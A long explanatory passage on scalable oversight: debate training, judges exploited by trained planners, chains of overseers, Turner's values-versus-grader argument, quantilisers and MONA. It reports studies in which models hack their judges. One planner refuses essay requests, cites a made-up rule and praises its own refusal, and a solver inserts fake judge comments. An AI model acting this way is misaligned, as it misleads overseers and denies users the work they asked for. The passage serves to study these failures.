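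The two findings can both be right, because the amount of optimisation was so different. By the formula for best-of-n sampling given earlier, the best of 20 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about two nats. This method selects only among answers the model would have written anyway, and the selection on one question has no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning can make initially very rare behaviour appear in nearly every answer, as it did in the DeepMind baseline. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough for best-of-20 sampling but fail against reinforcement learning. This remains a guess, since DeepMind's frozen-critic runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment's small sample could have hidden a modest benefit from a better critic. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also had no private reasoning, so the critics often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real one,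 which made the judge suspicious.

Older evidence suggests that much of debate's benefit may come from something other than rebuttal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. A version of GPT-4 Turbo acted as judge and saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both and compared the judge's average final confidence in that debater. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

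The trained debaters won more often, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Unopposed consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The tricks consultants learned seem to have been partly specific to the judge used in their training. Debaters' success with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o judge, while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

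Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% when it read one consultant, 72% when the researchers combined its separate verdicts on a consultant for each side, and 75% when it read both consultants together. Its accuracy was 77% in debates, where the speakers could also answer each other. Seven of the nine points gained therefore came from reading both sides, and debates with only one turn each, which left no chance to reply, did just as well as those with replies. Over training, the debaters also almost doubled the amount they quoted from the story, which gave the judge more evidence.

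Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers. The DeepMind experiment showed that it does, though only for mathematics and with a judge from the same model family as the planner. Guan and Hou report that their small models instead settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

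Even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that models that already had aims of their own could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to prevent this by beginning with models that don't collude and giving them opposed rewards from the start.

Kenton and colleagues would next like to train on tasks that have no answer key, such as judging the quality of writing or doing open-ended research. They expect a judge to find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on these tasks. It would also be harder to detect whether the planner had exploited the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a smaller planner with a smaller judge and using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal mistakes that the stronger model recognises, but the planner could still exploit any that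 the judge and the stronger model share.

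## Whether a stronger judge, or a chain of judges, keeps pace

Most of the judges described so far stayed the same while a planner trained against them. Developers could instead upgrade the judge whenever they upgrade the planner. This will work only if judging improves about as fast as planning, and if a judge as capable as the planner remains reliable when the planner trains against it.

### Does the supervisor learn what the planner learns?

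Suppose an AI supervisor can help people foresee a plan's effects over the next day. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. Later it can plan years ahead, and it proposes something that will go badly wrong in the third year. The supervisor doesn't detect the problem, and people approve the plan.

Researchers who are hopeful about AI supervision accept that a supervisor could fall behind the planner it judges, but they ask how the planner learned to plan years ahead. Like the supervisor, it can't have practised on plans that take years to carry out. Perhaps it reasons from general knowledge, or repeats a method that works for short plans. A supervisor could do the same, so anyone who expects it to fall behind has to explain why.

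In the simplest design, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one neural network. They receive the same data, and if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor receives the result too. People can ask the supervisor how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature, and it might answer that there is a 30% chance the temperature will fall and a 70% chance it won't change. With the supervisor's help, people then reward the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers. The supervisor's answers only have to be as accurate as the beliefs the planner acts on.

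This would help Ana a lot. If the planner has learned that the pumping test followed a wet winter, the supervisor has access to that fact and could warn her. But training has to make the supervisor use what the network has learned. Faithfully reporting what the planner has learned will often earn the supervisor a high reward because the report is accurate. However, people grade the supervisor's answers too, so an answer that only seems accurate to them earns just as much. Even the hopeful researchers worry about a planner that relies on information the supervisor's answers leave out.

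The planner could also store information outside the network, or build a successor that the supervisor doesn't understand. An optimist could reply that people would judge those actions too, including their effects on later oversight. And if the successor is hard to supervise only because it will build its own successor, that just moves the difficulty to a later step without explaining it.

Sceptics argue that checking a plan may be easier than producing one when the planner is trying to do good work, but not when it designs the plan to exploit the judge's grading method. This objection would apply even if planner and judge had the same information. Sceptics suspect that a planner of human ability that optimised only for a high grade could fool a judge of human ability, and they see no reason why this should change as both become more intelligent.

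The objection doesn't apply to tasks with a reliable check, such as multiplication. For other tasks, experiments can partly measure what the two sides disagree about. Optimists expect that laboratories can study reward hacking and test remedies well before it becomes dangerous. Sceptics doubt that the results would carry over to systems that act in the world with many tools.

### Larger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A frozen judge received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer. Without writing out any reasoning, it judged whether the final answer was right. The more strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", the higher the reward.

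Wang tested 12 combinations of planner and judge. In 11, the judge was at least as large as the planner, which should make judging easier than in most proposals for scalable oversight. The table shows how the smaller planner's answers to 200 new problems changed over 150 steps of training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
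| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% |

Wang measures how deeply the planner fools a judge by taking the wrong answers the judge would have rejected before training and calculating the share it accepts afterwards. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the depth is 40/80, or 50%. With the smaller planner, the depth settled at about 98% for the smallest Qwen judge in the table, 82% for the middle one and 37% for the largest. Larger judges were also fooled less deeply within the Llama and OLMo families. But size predicted the depth poorly across families, since it was 67% for the large Llama judge and 85% for the large OLMo judge.

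Even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, became much worse. At a fixed acceptance threshold, it went from accepting 16% of the smaller planner's wrong answers to accepting 47%, although it was about 15 times the planner's size. Simple errors could get past it. In one solution it accepted from the larger planner, every step is correct until the planner adds up the 5, 8 and 28 pictures that three people have drawn and gets 31 instead of 41.

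No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points on average. Wang therefore repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, to see whether the planners could have improved at all. The larger planner gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so its lack of progress under the judges seems to come from their verdicts. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its failure to improve to the judges. The judges probably did make it worse, because its accuracy was still 32% after the same number of steps with true answers, compared with 25% under the 3-billion-parameter judge.

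Accuracy during practice was misleading. Under that same judge, the share of correct practice answers from the smaller planner rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. A model in training samples its answers partly at random, and Wang found that after 50 steps, sampled answers to new problems had become 13 points more accurate, while the planner's most likely answers had hardly changed. It had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more consistently. Training on true answers had the same early effect, so this kind of improvement doesn't show that the planner is hacking or that it has learned more mathematics.

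Wang also asked whether a judge's resistance depends on its own quality or on its lead over the planner. The 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller planner, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. The planner reached a depth of 30% after about 17 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge and about 45 steps with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which suggests that the lead is not decisive.

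This comparison counts against the judge's lead over the planner as the main explanation. Across all 12 combinations, depth correlated more strongly with how well the judge had initially told right answers from wrong ones (−0.69) than with its lead (−0.30). But the difference could be chance, because there are so few combinations and many share a judge or a planner.

Only one judge was smaller than its planner, and it could solve almost as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%). Wang's experiment gives fairly good evidence that a better judge is exploited less, but hardly any about judges weaker than the planner. Kenton and colleagues did use a weaker judge in their debate training, and the solver exploited it sooner when they weakened it further. Wang's experiment also used only models that were small by the standards of 2026, one task, and one way of asking for a verdict.

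### Judges that reason before they grade

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that score a response immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. The responses were to general requests, such as writing an essay, which have no answer key, so the researchers treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold reward model. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then trained three other models using the Qwen models as judges.

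Every judge that scored without reasoning failed in the familiar way, with its own scores climbing towards 9 while those from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. They also fell when there was a penalty for moving away from the original model, and when the judge was given detailed marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120b.

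Planners trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b throughout training. Liu and colleagues also trained three versions of the larger judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens before giving a score. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 80, 86 and 89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Planners trained against the briefest version hacked it most severely, and those trained against the most thorough version generally earned the best scores from gpt-oss-120b.

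Agreement with the larger model did not by itself predict how well a judge would work as a reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached an agreement of 88, slightly above the 86 of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned. Yet planners trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge hacked it, while those trained with the smaller judge kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. A test on a fixed set of answers covers only the mistakes in those answers, and a planner produces others as it trains.

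Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from one of the successful planners and found the same strategy in all of them. When asked for a short essay on personal habits, for example, the planner refused, claimed that a rule forbade such essays, made up the text of that rule and praised its own refusal. They had seen similar behaviour in early experiments and had already warned against it in the judge's instructions. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still gave it high scores.

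The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this planner's responses to those of a stronger baseline model about 90% of the time. That result placed a modified Llama model with 8 billion parameters above Gemini 2.5.

The effect of the extra reasoning is therefore hard to assess. It seems to have removed mistakes that the small judges made but gpt-oss-120b didn't. The planners then exploited mistakes that both made, and their work scored well on the experiment's measure of success. The small judges may have learned these weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b, because they had trained on its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the planners hacked those judges in the ordinary way and earned low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

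The planners' scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the planners took that long to find the strategy. A researcher who had stopped at step 600 would have reported steady, moderate progress. But a reader can see in a few seconds that a refusal is not an essay, so people can catch this kind of failure by reading a small sample of outputs, even if they could never grade them all. They would have more trouble catching wrong answers that look like good work.

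### Asking several judges, and asking for an answer first

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that OpenAI's testers reacted differently from its users, which suggests consulting judges of different kinds. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether different language models protect each other from persuasive mistakes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou limited its reasoning so that it would make many mistakes, and it got only 21% of the problems right. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, and 20% were correct.

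A judge can overstate accuracy by more when fewer of the answers are right. If a share a of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, its acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by (1 − a)f − a(1 − t), which is at most 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the judge can overstate the results by up to 80 points, and here it did so by 74. For a planner that is right 84% of the time, the maximum is 16 points. This limit applies to average grades, however, and a single bad plan can do a lot of harm even if nearly all the others are good.

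Zhou then showed the answers to judges from other model families, which had taken no part in the training. After training, the Qwen judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, a Llama judge 57% and a Gemma judge 92%. In the same run, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 55%. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77% of the wrong answers.

If the three judges had erred independently, all of them would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. So before training, the panel did poorly largely because its judges tended to make the same mistakes. Afterwards, it did poorly mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. Zhou also used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the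 14-billion-parameter judge, which was still not involved in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges do not always share weaknesses to this extent. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, and those that had fooled the two larger ones did so only some of the time. A panel of judges may therefore help more in some settings than in Zhou's, but developers would have to test the panel after training a model against it. Measuring how often the judges agree on ordinary answers would not be enough.

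Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the planner's helped far more than adding judges. Zhou first told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer and reject the solution if in doubt, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The proposed answer seems to have influenced the recalculation. When the same model had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

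A judge that works independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen model could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so the limit was about 7%. In a still stricter version, the judge never saw the planner's answer. When this version was used as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and training did not weaken it.

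But a planner that solves 21% of the problems is of little use when the judge can solve 93%. The remedy works best when the judge can already do the task, while scalable oversight is meant for tasks the judge can't do. Zhou tested less capable judges on computer programs. Each judge picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou measured how far its verdicts on the chosen programs overstated their true success rate. Writing its own solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the overstatement from 59 to 64 points.

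The method also needs an answer that the judge can compare exactly, and a water plan doesn't have one. Ana could still use part of the method by estimating the drought yield of the boreholes from other records before opening the plan. The figure of 30 million litres might then surprise her, whereas if she read the plan first, she might well choose the records that seemed to confirm it.

### Is the contest fair at equal ability?

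*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures how both sides improve as models become more capable. The researchers had language models play four games, called Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In each game an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. They gave every model a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, both on the Elo scale. If the overseer's rating is O and the opponent's is P, the overseer should win with probability

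1 / (1 + 10^((P − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that leads by 400 points wins 10 games in 11, or about 91%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expect a model below some level of ability to play a game hopelessly, and a model above some higher level to gain nothing from further ability. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Between these levels, they assume skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. The slopes of the two sides' lines show which side benefits more from being smarter.

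The answer differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did almost no better. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, mainly because they more often produced an entry that met the game's other requirements. Among the entries that met those requirements, the ones from smarter opponents were no harder to detect.

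These results give the hopeful researchers some support, because as models became more capable, they often improved at overseeing at least as much as at evading oversight. But the opponents acted on instructions and were not trained against a particular overseer. The games therefore provide little evidence about the sceptics' objection, which concerns a planner that has learned how its judge grades.

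### A chain of overseers

If overseers do well against opponents only slightly more capable than themselves, developers could build a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system people want to use. Recursive reward modelling has the same structure, with each generation of helpers used to evaluate the next. Every step has to succeed, so *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* multiplies the probabilities of success at each step.

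More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose that general ability adds one point of skill at the game for every point gained, for both overseers and opponents, and that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The chain divides this distance into equal parts. The result depends on how the first overseer compares with the final system at the game itself:

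| Steps in the chain | First overseer trails by 400 | First overseer leads by 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 93.8% |

When the first overseer trails, a single step requires it to beat an opponent rated 400 points higher. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent rated 200 points higher and wins 24% of the time. Both must win, which happens 5.8% of the time. When the first overseer leads, a second step increases each lead from 400 to 600 points, so each overseer wins 96.9% of the time and both win 94.0% of the time. A third step adds more risk than it removes.

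The two cases differ in how an overseer fares against an opponent of the same general ability. In the first, they are evenly matched, so even the smallest step up leaves the overseer slightly behind. In the second, the overseer would be 800 points ahead. If this advantage is large enough, a chain can succeed where a single step would probably fail. If the final system is 1,600 points more capable than the first overseer but leads it by only 400 at the game, oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 96.1% with four. A chain is therefore valuable if overseeing is much easier than evading oversight at equal ability, and harmful if it isn't, so the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute between the hopeful researchers and the sceptics.

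For the four games, the researchers calculated the best number of steps from their fitted lines. Against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge that picked a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, so the 51.7% is close to chance. The rates fell further against still stronger systems.

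These percentages are extrapolations. The models in the experiments had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two of them were 400 points apart. The researchers assumed that neither side reaches a ceiling. The true figures could be much higher if opponents stop improving before overseers do, and lower if overseers stop first.

### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the chances of success assumes the steps are independent, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors better or worse. In the example with two steps of 24%, suppose the same thing decides both contests, perhaps whether the developers chose a task that is easy to check. The two overseers would then usually win or lose together, and the chain could succeed up to 24% of the time instead of 5.8%.

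A flaw that one model passes to the next has the opposite effect. In the more favourable example, the first overseer wins 96.9% of the time. The model it approves may still have learned to trust confident explanations, a habit that did no damage in the first contest. If this habit lowers that model's chance of winning the next contest to 80%, the chain succeeds 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a single step. Zhou's judges show that models from different companies can share weaknesses of roughly this kind, and successive models from one company may share more of them.

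An overseer that wins a game of Backdoor Code by spotting a problem has protected people from one program, but the model that wrote the program is no more trustworthy as the next overseer. To continue the chain, developers would have to retrain that model and check whether the retraining had worked. They might get several attempts if they noticed each failure, and the formula doesn't count these. But if they kept retraining until the overseer stopped objecting, they would be selecting a model by the overseer's verdict, and the model might have learned only what that overseer misses.

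Developers who want to use these formulas would therefore need to measure the win rates again after the stronger system has trained against its overseer.

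## Proposals that stop the planner from searching for high grades

Developers could change the planner so that it has less reason or opportunity to look for the judge's mistakes, instead of improving the judge. They could give the planner an aim other than a high grade, limit how hard it searches, or reward it for one step at a time.

### The child who wants praise

Alex Turner's essay *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) describes a mother whose son misbehaves at school. Turner gives her two unrealistic options. She can make the boy care intensely about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

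At first the mother can't tell which boy she has. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates any plan that involves him more highly. Evaluation-child works this out and starts spending time near the gym. As he understands her better, he finds larger mistakes in her judgement, and eventually something unrelated to school that would make her give him an absurdly high rating. Value-child could make the same discoveries, but they wouldn't help him get any work done, so he has no use for them.

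Value-child still plans. In one version of the story, his friends at school start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. Like the shopper who compares a few routes, he picks the better of two options without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who values sweets might reach for them when he sees them, plan a trip to the shop when he is hungry, and salivate when he hears the word. If he stopped salivating at the word, he would still value sweets. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about marks and one who cares slightly more about learning will both study. A value can therefore be imperfect and still lead to roughly the right behaviour. A grader has less room for error if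 a planner searches every possible plan for the highest score, because a single badly overrated plan can get that score.

Turner argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking has a further protection. Suppose a planner that values diamonds could either improve its diamond press or imagine in detail a manipulative mind that would convince it to adopt a worthless plan. It can predict that the second option won't produce diamonds, so it works on the press. It may still overrate some plans by accident, as the optimiser's curse implies, but it has a reason to keep those errors small. Turner compares the agent to a kind man who becomes violent only in one holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away.

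This protection requires the planner to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it far. The 5,000-year evaluators had the same difficulty when they decided which plans were safe to open. The planner is better placed than they were, because nobody is choosing its thoughts to get past its defences. But it could still stumble on a misleading idea with no warning signs, and Turner accepts that bad inputs can fool such an agent.

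### Values can be wrong too

One critic replied that Turner had described the risk of one approach without comparing it with the risk of the other. Nearly every proposal for making AI systems safe relies on people for information about what is good, and that information influences which plans the system carries out. This process can go wrong whether the system ends up pursuing a high grade or pursuing what the grade is meant to measure.

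The mother, for example, might end up with a boy who values difficult challenges instead of hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Developers who want diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward a planner for producing the pictures. Or they might reward it whenever it thought about pretty, transparent stones, in which case it would make diamonds for a while and later fill the world with quartz.

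The proponents answered that values don't have to be perfect. They gave the example of a person with a hidden value that takes over only when he sees a particular QR code. His life would probably turn out much the same without that value. The critic agreed that small gaps in a value often do no harm. He was worried about values aimed at the wrong thing, because a planner aimed at quartz will pursue it just as effectively as another planner pursues diamonds.

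Another reader suggested that making a planner want a grade must at least be riskier than making it want diamonds, because developers also have to build a grader that the planner can't exploit. The critic answered that this depends on how hard each step is. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of making a planner want the grade and a 60% chance of building a good enough grader, so they succeed 54% of the time. If they have only a 40% chance of making a planner want real diamonds, the two steps are more likely to work. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The critic suspected that a developer who had learned to instil values correctly would also have solved most of the grading problem, because both depend on conveying what people want.

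A planner that follows a grader also has the advantage that its developers don't have to decide in advance what they value. If they don't know whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can give the highest grade to a plan that helps them find out. If they change their minds after training, they can change what the planner does by changing the grader. A planner with fixed values of its own would not adjust to their later opinions in this way. This advantage lasts only as long as plans that improve the grader's judgement score higher than every plan that deceives it.

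On balance, the parable gives developers a good reason not to make a high grade the planner's only aim when they have a choice. It doesn't show how often developers would succeed in giving the planner the aim they intended.

### The same conflict seen from outside

Other critics thought that the planner with its own values seems free of internal conflict only because Turner's account leaves out the developer. The planner she trains may understand the word "diamond" slightly differently from her. If it makes something that fits its own understanding but not hers, she will see it as exploiting a loophole, even though by its own standards it has found a clever way to make diamonds. If she uses a grader instead, the grader's understanding may differ from hers in the same way.

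Suppose a planner that values diamonds discovers a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in the crystals. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so it has to decide how impure a crystal can be and still count as a diamond. The search for cheaper methods will keep producing such borderline cases, and the planner has to keep the methods it finds from distorting its concept of a diamond.

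Turner's essay answers a similar objection with an example. If a father likes latte and his son likes mocha, the son just has a different taste and isn't searching for drinks his father would dislike. Similarly, a planner with the wrong values has no particular reason to widen the gap between its values and its developers', whereas a planner that aims only for a high grade gains from every grading mistake it finds.

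The distinction is real, but it is reassuring only in some circumstances. A father and son can each buy their own drink, but a powerful planner and its developers may want the same land, energy and factories for different purposes. Turner himself warns that a planner could take resources away from people in pursuing its goals. The planner might also have a reason to deceive developers who tried to correct it, so it could end up attacking their judgement after all.

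A long comment on the essay raises a different difficulty, that values may change form as an agent becomes more capable. The commenter imagines value-child staying on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him, and taking his lessons online. His old habits, such as leaving a distracting conversation, help little there. To keep working, he has to realise that he values working hard and plan for it deliberately. The commenter expects a very capable agent to do this with all its values, work out what each one is for, and combine them into a single goal. The exact wording of that goal would matter a great deal, as it does for a grader. A kind person might reason this way from "don't kill" and "be a good friend" to an ideology that justifies terrible acts.

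Another commenter doubted that this happens often. Most children who learn to be good friends don't abandon the idea when they become thoughtful adults, partly because their existing values make them unwilling to. Turner likewise expects a planner that values diamonds to refuse any change to itself that would lead to fewer diamonds. The only evidence for this so far comes from people, who don't redesign their own minds. Turner also quotes Charles Foster's caveat that a value learned in one setting won't necessarily influence behaviour in another where the developers want it to.

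### Where the values would come from

Turner suggests taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. A person or program still has to decide whether it has collected one, so the proposal keeps a grader in training, and Turner doesn't claim otherwise. He objects to an agent that ends up wanting the grader's approval. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) adds that it is easy to tell plausible stories about training in which the grader doesn't have to withstand every possible attack.

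The simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from people's choices between short clips is a small example. Nobody had to define a backflip, and the trained robot probably contained something closer to "do a backflip" than to "find out what the raters like". The raters only had to be right about the clips they saw, not about every video that anyone could have made to fool them.

This is a much easier standard for a judge to meet, but judges don't always meet it. The robot hand learned from ordinary ratings to appear to grasp an object without doing so. In the DeepMind experiment on debate, the solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Neither system had to aim for high grades for this to happen. Turner's account depends on the model acquiring the right value before it comes across behaviour that earns the reward without deserving it,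 and then steering itself away from such behaviour. The account is plausible and testable, but it is much weaker evidence than a trained model would be.

Developers would also need to find out which value they had instilled. Suppose an agent in the platform game CoinRun trains on levels where the coin is always at the far right. It may learn to go to the coin or to go to the right-hand wall, and it behaves the same in both cases until someone moves the coin. Moving the coin is easy, but to check a planner that writes water plans for cities, people would have to think of the equivalent test and then judge the result.

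For this reason, the critic thought amplification, debate and research into models' internal workings would be just as useful to someone who accepted Turner's argument. These methods help developers notice when a planner has learned something slightly different from what they wanted. The proponents agreed that training with amplification or debate would probably produce agents with direct goals instead of agents that want approval. They still thought the argument should change research priorities, because otherwise people would waste years trying to build a grader that nothing can exploit. So the two sides disagree more about how good the judges used in training have to be than about whether to use better ones.

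### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Developers who can't be sure of a planner's goals could limit how hard it searches. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, instead of looking for the highest score. If the threshold is a trillion diamonds, a plan that tricks the grader into writing down a number with a thousand digits has no advantage over an honest plan to make a trillion and one diamonds.

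But the satisficer does not avoid deceptive plans either. If 1,000 honest plans and a million deceptive ones pass the threshold, and the satisficer picks one at random, it will pick a deceptive one 99.9% of the time. Capping the score leaves the same problem, because the outcome depends on how many honest and deceptive plans tie at the cap and how the planner chooses among them.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method for choosing a plan, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some process that people already trust, such as asking an experienced engineer. It ranks the plans by grade and keeps the best-graded ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. Then it draws one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, this is like collecting a very large number of engineers'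 plans, keeping the top 1%, and picking one at random.

The method gives a guarantee about harm that doesn't depend on the grader. Let p(x) be the probability of plan x in the base distribution, and let c(x) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The quantiliser divides the probabilities of the plans it keeps by q, so that they add up to 1, and gives the others a probability of zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times its harm, so

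expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) × c(x) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If one in a million plans by engineers would cause a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's plans would. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous and the grader overrates all of them. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful and all the harmful plans get top grades, they make up 1% of the plans the quantiliser keeps, whereas a planner that picked the highest grade would always choose a harmful plan.

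The guarantee for a single plan weakens as the system carries out more of them. At a risk of one in 10,000 per plan, 1,000 independent plans carry about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. The guarantee is also useless if one in 100 of the engineers' plans is disastrous, because its limit on the risk is then 100 times 1%, or 100%.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n plans drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. The best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times as harmful, on average, as a single sample. This helps explain why selecting among 20 answers can be so much less harmful than reinforcement learning.

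The usual RLHF penalty gives no such guarantee, because it limits only the average divergence from the reference model. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, one in 100,000 of the model's outputs scored above a million, and such outputs were ten trillion times as likely as in the reference model.

### Choosing the base distribution and the cut-off

The quantiliser gives up performance for safety. Suppose true value and grading error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of plans by grade then have a true value about 1.9 above average, compared with 3.4 for the best-graded of a million plans. A quantiliser with q set to one in a million would slightly exceed 3.4, but it could be a million times as harmful as the base distribution.

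A smaller q doesn't always give a better plan, either. If the grader's errors have a heavy enough tail, the average true value of the remaining plans eventually falls as q shrinks, as it did when the acceptance threshold rose in the earlier example. The guarantee limits the harm these plans can do but doesn't ensure any benefit.

The proponents of the 5,000-year argument object that nobody has said what the base distribution should be or where to put the cut-off. They doubt that any cut-off would work if the base distribution makes every sequence of actions equally likely. Nearly all random sequences achieve nothing, so even the top 1% would produce almost no diamonds. Suppose one sequence in 10^20 makes a useful number of them. To find such plans, the quantiliser must use a q of about 10^-20, and the guarantee then allows up to 10^20 times the harm expected from the base distribution. That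 is acceptable only if harmful sequences are far rarer than one in 10^20. If plans that build persuasive programs are about as common among random sequences as plans that build working diamond factories, the guarantee offers no useful protection.

The objection is weaker when the base distribution comes from people. Ana's city could collect the plans of competent water engineers and estimate from past projects how often such plans go badly wrong. A plan from the top 1% might be all the city needs, but it would seldom be one that no engineer would have thought of, and many people want powerful planners for exactly such plans. The critic who disagreed with Turner made a similar point about planners that consider only plans like those people have already tried. He thought this restriction would make planners meaningfully safer for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans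 and face the original problem again.

A computer would also have to imitate the engineers, since they can't write millions of plans. Any mistake in the imitation affects the guarantee. If engineers propose a certain disastrous plan once in a million times and the imitation proposes it once in 10,000, the upper limit on the chance that the planner chooses it at q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Such errors are hard to detect because these plans almost never appear in the data.

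### Rewarding one step at a time

A planner that acts over many steps can use the early ones to set up a high grade later. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes the reward for doing so.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Suppose Ana's planner first chooses which pumping test to rely on, and later writes a water plan that she grades. If it chooses the wet-year test, the finished plan looks cheap and gets a 9. If it chooses a dry-year test, the plan gets a 6. The 9 reinforces the earlier choice as well as the writing, so the planner learns to choose the wet-year test, whether or not Ana notices that the choice of test matters.

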